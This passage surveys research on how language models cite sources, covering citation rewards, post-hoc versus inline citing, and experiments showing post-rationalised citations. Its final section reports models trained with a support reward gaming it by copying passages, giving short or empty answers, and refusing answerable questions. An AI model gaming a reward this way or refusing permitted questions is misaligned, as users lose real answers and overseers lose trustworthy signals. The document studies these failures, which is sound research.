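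It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the citation reward. The researchers switched it off after step 650 of 4,000 because it had stopped improving and its many calls to the judge slowed training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 and kept it on until the end because citation quality had dropped.

Shao and colleagues also trained two copies of the step-650 model until step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without it. The copy with the reward averaged 60.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for the other. They conclude that the rubrics account for most of the gains.

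That seems right for overall report quality. The comparison is much weaker evidence about citations, because both copies had already trained with the reward for 650 steps and the researchers did not report separate citation scores for them. Citation precision and recall do make up half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score, which was 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it, so a large loss in citation quality would probably have been visible. The most likely explanation is that a model keeps its citation habits for a while after the reward stops, and the later drop suggests that they eventually fade. A proper test would leave the reward out from the first step, but Shao and colleagues do not report one.

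*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two intermediate versions of DR Tulu. At step 1,000, citation precision was 90.6 and recall was 76.1. At step 1,900, with the reward still off, they were 88.6 and 73.7. The decline fits with a citation habit that slowly fades, but on a test with 100 questions, a drop this small could be due to chance.

### DeepRubric and the number of citations

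Zhu and colleagues trained a similar agent, DeepRubric, from the same Qwen3-8B model. Their main change was to gather evidence on a topic first, then write both the question and its rubric from that evidence. The citation reward makes up 20% of the total score, and its support part is the same as DR Tulu's. The form part is more elaborate:

form = *v* × *m* × (0.7 + 0.1 × *d* + 0.2 × *n*)

Here *v* is the share of identifiers that are valid, and *m* is the share of cited claims with at least 18 characters and four words or similar units. The spread, *d*, is higher when the citations cover much of the report, are evenly spaced and centre on its middle. The count, *n*, is the number of different valid sources divided by six, capped at 1.

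The last two terms don't measure whether a citation is correct. If someone asks only how long the Ellery Bridge is, the county survey is enough, and *n* would be 1/6. Citing five more sources would raise the reward even if they added nothing. It is more reasonable to expect six sources spread through a long research report, where the terms may stop an agent from putting all its citations in one paragraph.

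They also carry little weight. Raising *d* and *n* from their lowest to their highest possible values adds at most 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the citation reward, which is 0.024 of the total score. But training compares reports on the same question, so even a small bonus can matter when they are otherwise equally good.

DeepRubric came close to DR Tulu's citation results on ScholarQA-CS2 with far less training, scoring 91.5 for precision and 72.2 for recall. In a blind comparison of 30 pairs of reports, human evaluators preferred DeepRubric's citations in 11 pairs and DR Tulu's in 7, with 12 ties. This sample is too small to show a difference. Zhu and colleagues kept the same mix of rewards in all their experiments, so the effects of the count and spread terms are unknown.

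DeepRubric's model had much of its citation quality before reinforcement learning began. After it imitated only 200 examples from GPT-5.1, its citation precision was 83.9 and its recall was 61.4. DR Tulu had a precision of 65.3 and a recall of 51.6 after imitating about 16,000 examples. The two projects differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the quality of the examples may matter more than their number.

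### The same citation under different scores

DR Tulu and DeepRubric reward citations for being correctly formatted and for supporting the claim, while SelfCite rewards them for pointing to text that influenced the model's answer. The table shows how four possible citations, all with valid identifiers, would score if a model wrote that the Ellery Bridge is 380 metres long.

| Cited passage | Form | Support | SelfCite's reward |
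|---|---|---|---|
| County survey, the only source of the length | Full credit | Full credit | High |
| County survey, when the town history also gives 380 metres | Full credit | Full credit | Near zero |
| An entry for another bridge, whose length the model took for the Ellery Bridge's | Full credit | No credit | High |
| A page on ferries that did not affect the answer | Full credit | No credit | Strongly negative |

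In the second row, removing the survey barely changes the statement's probability because the length is also in the town history. SelfCite would therefore tend to cite both, although the reader needs only one. A similar problem arises when the model learned the fact in training, because the statement stays probable without any source.

In the third row, SelfCite would favour the passage that caused the error. This could help someone trace the error, but the reward does not show that the statement is wrong. A support judge would catch the error if it detected that the entry was for another bridge.

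Passages that influence an answer often support it too, which is why selecting citations by influence improved the support scores that GPT-4o gave on LongBench-Cite. The citation scores for DR Tulu and DeepRubric do not show whether training for support also produces citations to passages that influenced the answer.

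## A direct comparison of citing while writing and citing afterwards

Most of the systems described so far were tested on their own datasets with their own scores, so their results are hard to compare. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four datasets to compare having the model write citations along with the text and adding them in a later step. The paper recommends citing afterwards as the first choice for high-stakes applications, and citing while writing where precision matters most, such as in strict claim verification.

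### Four types of method in each order

| Type | Citing while writing | Citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (instructions only) | The prompt asks for a citation after each statement | The prompt asks for an answer, then for citations inserted into it |
| Retrieval-augmented | The same, with a search program that finds and ranks evidence first | The same, with the same kind of search |
| Fine-tuned | LongCite 8B | CiteBART, which suggests citations for sentences in scientific papers |
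| Advanced | CoT Citation, which retrieves evidence and reasons step by step before citing | CEG, which repeatedly retrieves evidence, attaches citations and checks them |

All the methods used Llama 3.1 8B except CiteBART, which uses BART, an older and much smaller model.

None of the datasets suited both citing while writing and citing afterwards, so the researchers adapted them. ALCE and LongBench-Cite contain questions that call for a cited answer, so to test citing afterwards, the researchers had the model write an answer without citations and then add them. REASONS contains sentences from scientific papers that need a citation, so to test citing while writing, they gave the model a list of candidate titles and asked it to rewrite the sentence with a citation in it. For FEVER, the model generated a given claim together with a citation to test citing while writing, and added a citation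 to the fixed claim to test citing afterwards.

On REASONS and FEVER, the model therefore had almost nothing to write, whether it cited while writing or afterwards. Those datasets mostly test whether it can find a source for an existing sentence.

### What the scores measure

Each item has a reference list of sources. Precision is the share of the model's citations that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the model cites. Saxena and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two "correctness", although it doesn't measure whether the answer is true or directly measure whether the cited sources support it. For example, if the list for an item about the length of the Ellery Bridge contains only the county survey, citing an engineer's report that gives the same figure counts as a mistake.

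The paper defines coverage as the share of reference citations present in the response. Coverage and recall scores often differ widely, although this definition sounds the same as recall. CoT Citation had a recall of 88.1% and a coverage of 27.2% on FEVER, while CEG had a recall of 6.6% and a coverage of 78.2% on LongBench-Cite. One figure in the paper labels the measure "entailed coverage", so coverage may depend partly on a support checker. This uncertainty matters because the main advantage of citing afterwards is in coverage.

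### The results depend on which methods are paired

The table gives the percentages for the advanced methods and the retrieval-augmented ones.

| Dataset | Methods | Correctness: while writing | Correctness: afterwards | Coverage: while writing | Coverage: afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Advanced | 20.5 | 42.2 | 37.2 | 74.8 |
| | Retrieval | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| LongBench-Cite | Advanced | 12.1 | 11.5 | 65.2 | 78.2 |
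| | Retrieval | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| REASONS | Advanced | 27.2 | 25.9 | 97.0 | 98.9 |
| | Retrieval | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| FEVER | Advanced | 93.7 | 76.6 | 27.2 | 74.4 |
| | Retrieval | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |

The paper's main findings come from the advanced methods. On ALCE, citing afterwards had about twice the correctness and coverage of citing while writing. On FEVER, citing while writing reached 94% correctness but only 27% coverage, while citing afterwards reached 77% correctness (the paper's text gives 75%) and 74% coverage. On REASONS, the two approaches performed about equally.

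But CoT Citation and CEG differ in much more than when they cite. The retrieval-augmented methods are better matched because they use the same model and the same kind of search. Among these methods, citing afterwards still had higher coverage on every dataset, though only slightly on REASONS. Citing while writing had higher correctness on three of the four datasets, and averaged 38%, compared with 34% for citing afterwards. The gap in correctness on ALCE shrank from almost 22 points to about two.

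Retrieval usually made a bigger difference than whether the model cited while writing or afterwards. On FEVER, adding retrieval raised correctness from 27% to 77% for citing while writing and from 21% to 67% for citing afterwards. On LongBench-Cite, coverage rose from 11% to 58% and from 6% to 78%, respectively. On REASONS, however, coverage fell by 13 to 15 points.

On ALCE, zero-shot citing afterwards, which uses no search, scored 88.1% for correctness with perfect precision, while the same approach with retrieval scored 34.0%. The paper does not explain this strange result. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to cite that well from instructions alone, so the score may reflect a problem with the evaluation. Averaged over every run in the study, correctness was 32% for citing afterwards and 28% for citing while writing. Excluding the zero-shot runs on ALCE reverses the order, with averages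 of 28% and 30%.

### What the human raters found

Two university library staff with experience of checking AI citations rated 100 outputs for each method on each dataset. They marked an answer as correct only if its cited sources backed every claim. Citing afterwards produced correct answers 78% of the time, compared with 69% for citing while writing. Some outputs had a citation that was invented or came from outside the reference collection: 37% with citing afterwards and 41% with citing while writing.

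This is the best evidence for citing afterwards, because people judged support directly. But the averages combine different sets of runs, since LongCite ran only on ALCE and LongBench-Cite, and CiteBART only on REASONS. The averages also include the zero-shot runs, so they don't show whether the difference holds between the two retrieval-augmented methods.

The human ratings also suggest that the reference lists were too narrow. Averaged over all runs, fewer than half of the citations matched the lists with either method, yet the raters found most answers fully supported. LongCite's scores suggest the same. It scored 13.4% for correctness on LongBench-Cite in this comparison, but its citation F1 on the same benchmark was 73.8 when SelfCite used GPT-4o to judge support.

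### Is citing afterwards the better first choice?

The study gives reasonable support for citing afterwards when a developer wants to find more sources for existing text. It gives much weaker support for making this the first choice in medicine or law. More than a third of the outputs still had an invented or off-list citation, and attaching a citation does not correct the claim. If an answer wrongly gives the length of the Ellery Bridge as 420 metres, adding a link to the county survey leaves the error in the text, and only readers who open the link can discover it.

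Saxena and colleagues list RARR as a method of citing afterwards, but they did not run it. Their results are relevant to RARR's search for evidence but not to its edits, because none of their scores measures preservation or compares the text before and after an edit.

The study also did not test trained self-critique, since LongCite does not grade its own sentences as Self-RAG does. LongCite scored lower on correctness than ordinary Llama with retrieval, at 25.3% against 31.9% on ALCE and 13.4% against 16.7% on LongBench-Cite. Saxena and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can supplement retrieval but not replace it. That is plausible, but one model's scores against narrow reference lists are little evidence about training in general. The study did not run LongCite and CiteBART on the same dataset, so it does not directly compare trained methods.

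### Other comparisons of the two orders

Whether it is better to cite while writing or afterwards may depend on how well the model already cites. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test that removed the citations from finished answers and added new ones wherever a similarity score passed a threshold. The wording of the answers stayed the same, so the test isolated the effect of the citations. Replacing the citations helped only with models that cited poorly. It lowered both precision and recall for models that cited well, though a better matching method might have done less harm.

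An earlier paper, *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023), compared citing afterwards with training a model to cite. The researchers had a model write several answers from retrieved passages, then used an entailment model to link each sentence to the passage that best supported it. They trained the answering model on the best-supported answers and also trained it to list any sentences without support. The table shows citation recall on ASQA, which was not in the training data.

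| Method | text-bison (Google) | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory, then cite with an entailment model | 38.0 | 33.6 |
| Prompt to cite while writing | 47.3 | 38.2 |
| Train to cite while writing | 65.9 | 50.2 |
| Train, then search again and rewrite | 73.2 | 64.0 |

Training did much better than citing afterwards, but the comparison is uneven. The model that cited afterwards wrote its answers without seeing any passages, so some of its claims may have had no source in the collection. The same entailment model also chose the training examples and scored the results. As with C2-Cite, correctness fell on QAMPARI, from 22.5 when text-bison answered from memory to 20.1 after training.

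The last row combines training with something close to revision. The trained model lists the sentences it could not support, the system searches for evidence about them, and the model writes a new answer. Ye and colleagues had it rewrite the whole answer because they found that this produced more fluent text than editing the old one. With text-bison, the extra searches also raised correctness on ASQA slightly, from 39.5 to 40.9.

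A more recent comparison favours citing afterwards in some respects. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested two approaches using Gemma 3 12B. In one, the model answered first and found evidence later. In the other, it was the base for ReClaim, a trained method that generates evidence for each claim as it writes. They scored how closely the cited text matched reference evidence, out of 100.

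| Dataset | Evidence found afterwards | ReClaim |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 75.1 | 42.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 16.8 | 10.3 |
| ExpertQA (questions across 32 fields) | 32.7 | 13.1 |

ReClaim's evidence was much closer in meaning to its claims than evidence found afterwards, with similarity scores of 69 to 78 compared with 42 to 57. But Yeginbergen and colleagues warn that a claim and a citation written together may resemble each other even if the source does not support the claim. The results also depended on the model. With Qwen3 8B, ReClaim scored 44.0 for matching the reference evidence on BioASQ, far above either result with Gemma.

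Citing while writing may miss sources because the model mostly cites the first documents it is given. In the study, each BioASQ question came with five documents, and 81.8% of the citations pointed to the first two. A search program that compares a finished claim with every document should be less affected by their order.

### Tests that revise the text

None of these experiments compares editing a finished answer with training the same generator to ground its answers. *FVA-RAG* (2025) compares Self-RAG with a method that drafts and then revises, both using GPT-4o. But it prompts GPT-4o to carry out Self-RAG's steps, so neither method trains the model.

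Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested revision on one small model, Qwen3 4B, which wrote cited briefs on 63 research topics. One repair dropped unsupported claims, another rewrote them, and a third reattached their citations. Each raised the share of cited claims that were supported from 44% to between 66% and 69%. But the briefs then cited only 27% to 30% of the papers on the reference list, down from 38.5%.

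Chaganti also showed the model more of each source before it wrote. Increasing the extracts from 400 to 1,500 characters raised support from 45% to 58%, while the share of reference papers cited stayed at about 40%. These briefs were longer than the ones in the repair test, so the two gains are not directly comparable. Still, some of the errors a revision step has to fix seem to come from showing the model too little of the source, and a developer can show it more without training it.

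Another experiment, in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), separates the effects of training and correction, though the model had no retrieved evidence. Small classifiers applied to the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B flagged claims that were probably false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for good retractions and corrections.

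The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors and 13 from retracting or correcting errors. The other 35 came from placing the corrections in the answer while the model was still writing, which seems to have made its later claims more careful. RARR can't have this effect because it edits the answer after it is written. An untrained Gemma with the same classifiers and corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so much of the benefit did not depend on training.

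## Correct citations that did not shape the answer

Most of the citation scores described so far depend on whether a source supports a claim. But a source can support a claim that the model wrote without using it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful citation:

1. The cited document is among those the system retrieved for the model.
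2. The document supports the claim, which makes the citation correct.
3. The document had a causal influence on the claim.

For example, when asked "What is the capital of Germany?", the model always answers "Berlin", but it can reach that answer and choose its citation in different ways.

| How the model reached "Berlin" | Document it cites | Does it support the claim? | Did it influence the claim? |
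|---|---|---|---|
| Read it in a document | The one stating that Berlin is the capital | Yes | Yes |
| Remembered it from training, then found a document that agrees | The one stating that Berlin is the capital | Yes | No |
| Used a document about Bonn | The one stating that Bonn is no longer the capital | No | Yes |
| Remembered it from training, then found a document containing the word "Berlin" | One about Berlin's nightlife | No | No |

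Only the first citation is faithful. The second is correct but given for the wrong reason, and a reader cannot tell the two apart because the answer and citation are the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite. Post-rationalisation can also produce incorrect citations, as the last row shows.

### The experiment behind "up to 57%"

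If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to the documents should not change it as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, each with five short Wikipedia passages. They then took a phrase from the answer that had a citation, typically about four tokens long, added it to the end of a passage that did not support the claim, and asked the question again. If the model cited the altered passage for the same phrase, they counted the citation as post-rationalised.

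*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, gives an example. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added the actor's name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage as well as the original two.

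| Passage they altered | Tests | New answer repeated the phrase | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| One the model had cited for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57% figure is the highest of the three results and excludes answers that no longer contained the phrase. As a share of all 702 tests, it would be 39%. All 273 citations pointed to a passage that the researchers had altered, so the figure does not estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The paper's abstract does not make this clear when it states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as a finding about current systems generally.

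The test also can't establish where an answer came from. Command R+ may have got its information about Carl Weathers from the two original passages and then added a third citation because it matched the name. That would be a bad citation, but the answer would still have come from the documents. The added phrase could also have acted as a hint. When the researchers supplied only the altered passage, the model produced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, although they had expected almost none. It did so in 30% or more of cases when given the passages it had originally cited.

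### Repeating the test on newer models

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They allowed only one citation per sentence, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the original one. They also added a control, running the same prompt without the added words. In their main test the control rate was essentially zero, so the added words caused the change.

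In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct final answers. The table shows how often each model moved its citation to an altered passage it had not cited before.

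| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

These rates are far below 57%, but they don't show that newer models cite more faithfully, because the model, prompt and choice of phrase all differed. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every answer, including those that no longer repeated the phrase.

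Training for correct answers did not seem to help. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, and the only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. However, the study gave the agents fixed passages, although their developers had trained them to search for their own.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, since the prompt told the models to answer only from the passages and the added words were in that passage. This interpretation is hard to accept in the Joker case, where the added words stop before naming the role, but the researchers did not check how often it applies.

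### Changing the fact in the source

Changing the fact itself is a more direct test of influence. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, they concluded that it had answered from memory.

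One question was when the Seljuk Empire began. The edited passages gave the year as 1866, but the model answered 1037 and cited two of those passages. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama. Within the Qwen family, it generally rose with size, to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The four larger models cited a source for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they did for other claims.

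The rates depend on how much the researchers changed the passages. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when they moved a date by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% when they moved it by 18 to 40 years (the study's default), and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model may have relied on the original passage and then sensibly fallen back on memory because the new date was absurd, so the smallest edits are probably the best guide to ordinary use.

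An earlier version of the test also left the true value in some passage titles, where the model could still read it. Fixing this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models could not tell claims made from memory apart from claims based on the passages. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory chooses a source that agrees with it. This is true in ordinary use when the source and the model's memory agree, because the citation is then correct and a support checker has no error to detect. In this experiment, however, none of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its remembered values contained those values, so a good support checker should have rejected the citations. The result is better evidence that these checkers overlook a changed date than that the failure is unavoidable.

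Measuring the effect of removing passages, as SelfCite does for its training reward, was only slightly better than guessing. The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. They had an average AUROC of 0.79, but they mostly detected whether the model could produce the fact without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do this for 220 of the original values, yet followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

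### How a model decides to cite

Some evidence from a model's internal activity suggests that citing and answering can be partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same questions twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal activity from one run into the other to see what made a citation more or less likely.

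For a question about the capital of Uganda, an important signal at the word "Uganda" in the question seemed to mark that the same name had appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers.

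This fits post-rationalisation, since a model that cites by matching names could cite a document it had not used. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not measure how much the two processes overlap. They also studied only one small model, mostly with a single document at a time.

The closest test on recent commercial models used suggestions from users instead of retrieved passages. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models questions with a suggested answer, then asked each question four more times without it. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four runs without it. They told the model to end with a line naming any information it had relied on. Claude Opus 5.5 named 10% of the influential suggestions, GPT-6.1-sol 17% and GPT-5.5 55%,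 but GPT-5.5 also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

These figures may not carry over to retrieved documents, which models are more used to citing. When Zhou and colleagues gave passages to Qwen3-8B, the model tended to make the opposite mistake by crediting a passage that had not changed its answer.

### Evidence that arrives before or after the claim

Evidence found after a draft is written cannot have caused the claims in that draft. Suppose a model writes that the Ellery Bridge opened in 1931, and a later search finds a town history that confirms the date. A citation to the town history is correct, but the history did not influence the answer. Wallat and colleagues call citations of this kind unfaithful by design.

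If RARR changes the bridge's length from 420 to 380 metres to match the county survey, however, the survey caused the new figure, so citing it is faithful. The revised answer then has one faithful citation and one that is only correct, and they look the same to the reader. The pipeline's record of its edits can show which is which. A trained model leaves no such record, so researchers have to use experiments to infer whether a source influenced the answer.

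With citation training, the source can at least influence the answer, because it is in the model's context as the model writes. The training does not guarantee this influence, because a reward for citing a source that supports the answer is just as high if the model answers from memory and then picks a source that agrees.

Developers can more directly train a model to report what influenced its answer. Zhou and colleagues took a model's own answers and corrected only the final line, so that it named a source if removing the source changed the answer and read "none" otherwise. Training on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy at reporting the influence of user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on influential and non-influential cases, and guessing scores 0.50. On passages from another benchmark, it rose from 0.66 to between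 0.77 and 0.84. But training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting the influence of other kinds of information, such as search results.

### When influence matters

Someone who only wants to know the length of the Ellery Bridge can open the county survey and find 380 metres. It makes no difference to them whether the model's figure came from the survey or from training. If it came from training, its agreement with the survey might even be slightly reassuring. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model provides independent support for a user's suggested answer if it would have given that answer anyway, but not if it merely adopts the suggestion. An answer from training could likewise support a document, provided the model did not learn the fact from that document.

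Wallat and colleagues think it matters more whether a cited source influenced the answer in law and medicine, where readers may struggle to judge whether a complicated document supports a claim. Such readers may trust an answer because its source is reputable, and that trust is misplaced if the model never used the source. This seems right, though having an expert reliably check that the source supports the claim would also protect them. The researchers did not test how unfaithful citations affect readers.

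Whether a source influenced the answer matters much more to someone who needs to predict what a model will do with new sources. If the county measures the bridge again and publishes a length of 385 metres, a model that relies on the survey will give the new figure, but one that has memorized 380 metres may repeat the old figure and cite the new survey. A developer who maintains a collection of laws or drug guidelines needs to know which will happen, and can't find out by checking whether the sources supported past answers.

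An auditor who wants to know the reasons for a decision also needs evidence that the cited source influenced it. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives the example of a compliance assistant that cites paragraph 7 of a document. The paper treats the citation as valid only if removing that paragraph changes the decision. Like SelfCite's reward, this rule undervalues a source when another one supports the same conclusion.

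Removal tests can also be hard to interpret. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited exactly the two expected documents. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. The test counted a change in the citations alone, so the seven documents may not have affected the answer itself.

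Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Omitting the citation would help the auditor but deprive other readers of a useful link. A system could instead state that the length came from memory and give the county survey as a place to check it.

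## How a model trained for support learned to copy

A sentence copied word for word from a retrieved passage easily meets Wallat and colleagues' conditions for a faithful citation, because the passage supports the sentence and almost certainly influenced it. But copying is little evidence that a model can explain its sources in its own words, and the copied text may not answer the question.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models with a support reward and found that they learned to copy. Some also learned to raise the reward by writing less, writing sentences with almost no content, or refusing to answer. The copying also violated the prompt, which had asked for answers in the model's own words.

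### Why copying pays

The support reward was the share of sentences that the checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, accepted. It accepts a sentence if it estimates the probability of support to be 0.5 or above. Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and as self-written otherwise.

Even before training, the checker rejected 15.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's self-written sentences on ASQA but only 4.2% of its copied ones. On ELI5, where explanations seldom match a passage closely, the figures were 23.9% and 3.0%. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers, human annotators also marked unsupported text more often in self-written sentences (12.2%) than in copied ones (1.9%).

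The effect on the reward follows from simple arithmetic. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, s_c the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share of self-written sentences that it accepts. Adding the two groups gives

reward = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than self-written ones (s_c > s_a), the reward rises as the model copies more. Suppose the checker accepts 80% of self-written sentences and 95% of copied ones. A model that copies 30% of its sentences has a reward of 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.845. Copying 80% raises the reward to 0.92, although the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable.

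The equation holds the two support rates fixed, which real training does not. But among real answers to the same question, those that copied more also tended to earn a higher reward, for every model and dataset. Picking the highest-scoring of eight answers also increased copying, so a pipeline that uses a support checker to choose between drafts has the same bias, even if nobody trains the model.

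### How GRPO uses the reward

The main experiments used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. As in DR Tulu's training, the model writes eight answers to the same question, and what counts is how each answer's reward compares with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes every token of an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if the advantage is negative. GRPO compares the answers' rewards with each other, so it does not need a second model to predict the expected reward.

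Suppose a town history contains the sentence "The bridge opened in May 1931 and replaced a ferry", and a county survey gives the Ellery Bridge's length and number of lanes. The table shows a group of just two invented answers.

| Answer | Sentence | Kind | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The bridge opened in May 1931 and replaced a ferry. | Copied | +1 |
| A | It spans 380 metres. | Self-written, supported | +1 |
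| A | Traffic crosses it in two lanes. | Self-written, supported | +1 |
| B | People have used a bridge here instead of a ferry since 1931. | Self-written, supported | −1 |
| B | At 380 metres long, it has room for two lanes. | Self-written, supported | −1 |
| B | Its builders chose steel to save money. | Self-written, unsupported | −1 |

Answer A has a reward of 1 and answer B has a reward of 2/3. Training therefore makes the copied sentence more probable and two good sentences in answer B less probable. Answer B could have matched answer A's reward by leaving out its last sentence, so the model can also increase its reward by writing less.

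Pham and colleagues checked how often this happens by calculating the advantages for answers from untrained models. GRPO would have had no effect on some sentences because their answer's reward was exactly average. Of the rest, it would have encouraged 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the self-written ones that were supported and informative. It would have discouraged 79.3% of the unsupported self-written sentences. So GRPO teaches a model to avoid unsupported claims, but it barely distinguishes copying a passage from explaining it.

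### Copying, brevity, emptiness and refusal

The table shows what happened to Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. Exact match is the share of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the model's answer. Empty sentences are supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that the checker would also accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
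|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with drift and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| Preference training | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

With plain GRPO, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers got much worse. Copying nearly doubled, and 81.0% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. ASQA's questions are ambiguous and have several right answers, so a 14-word reply was bound to miss many of them.

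Copying cannot explain the whole rise in reward. At the support rates measured before training, a model that copied every sentence would have reached a reward of only about 96. The model must also have chosen sentences that were easier to support, and writing far fewer sentences probably helped.

With plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of 99.8 while copying only 4.6% of its words. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released.", and its exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

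The drift penalty, usually called a KL penalty, lowers the training score as the model's predictions move away from the base model's. It is a standard part of GRPO, but the researchers had switched it off for the plain version. With the penalty on, copying on ASQA stayed near its original level, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. The rise in copying to 72.8% therefore came from training without a common safeguard, and developers who keep the penalty may see other problems first.

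The problem seems to differ by model. Across the study's five datasets, the drift penalty left Qwen3.5-4B refusing 43.9% of questions, up from 5.3%. Llama-3.2-3B refused slightly less often than before, but the share of its words that were copied rose from 40.3% to 49.4%. Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty would reduce both the shortcuts and the gain in reward, but they tested only one strength.

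The copy penalty subtracts a small amount from the reward for each copied word, set so that a copied sentence would earn no more, on average, than a self-written one. Qwen3.5-9B copied much less as a result, but it declined to answer almost two-thirds of the ASQA questions. Its average reward was still 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of these refusals as supported. Across all models and datasets, 47.2% of the refusals after this training were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

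One such question was about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. According to the passage, the state taxes winnings from elsewhere but not from its own lottery. Qwen3.5-4B replied that the passages did not contain the answer, both after training with the drift penalty alone and with both the drift and copy penalties.

Preference training on pairs ranked by the support reward also increased copying. When the researchers used only pairs whose two answers copied about equally, copying still rose, but by less, from 38.8% to 44.9%. Balancing the training pairs worked better for SelfCite, where the problem was overly long citations.

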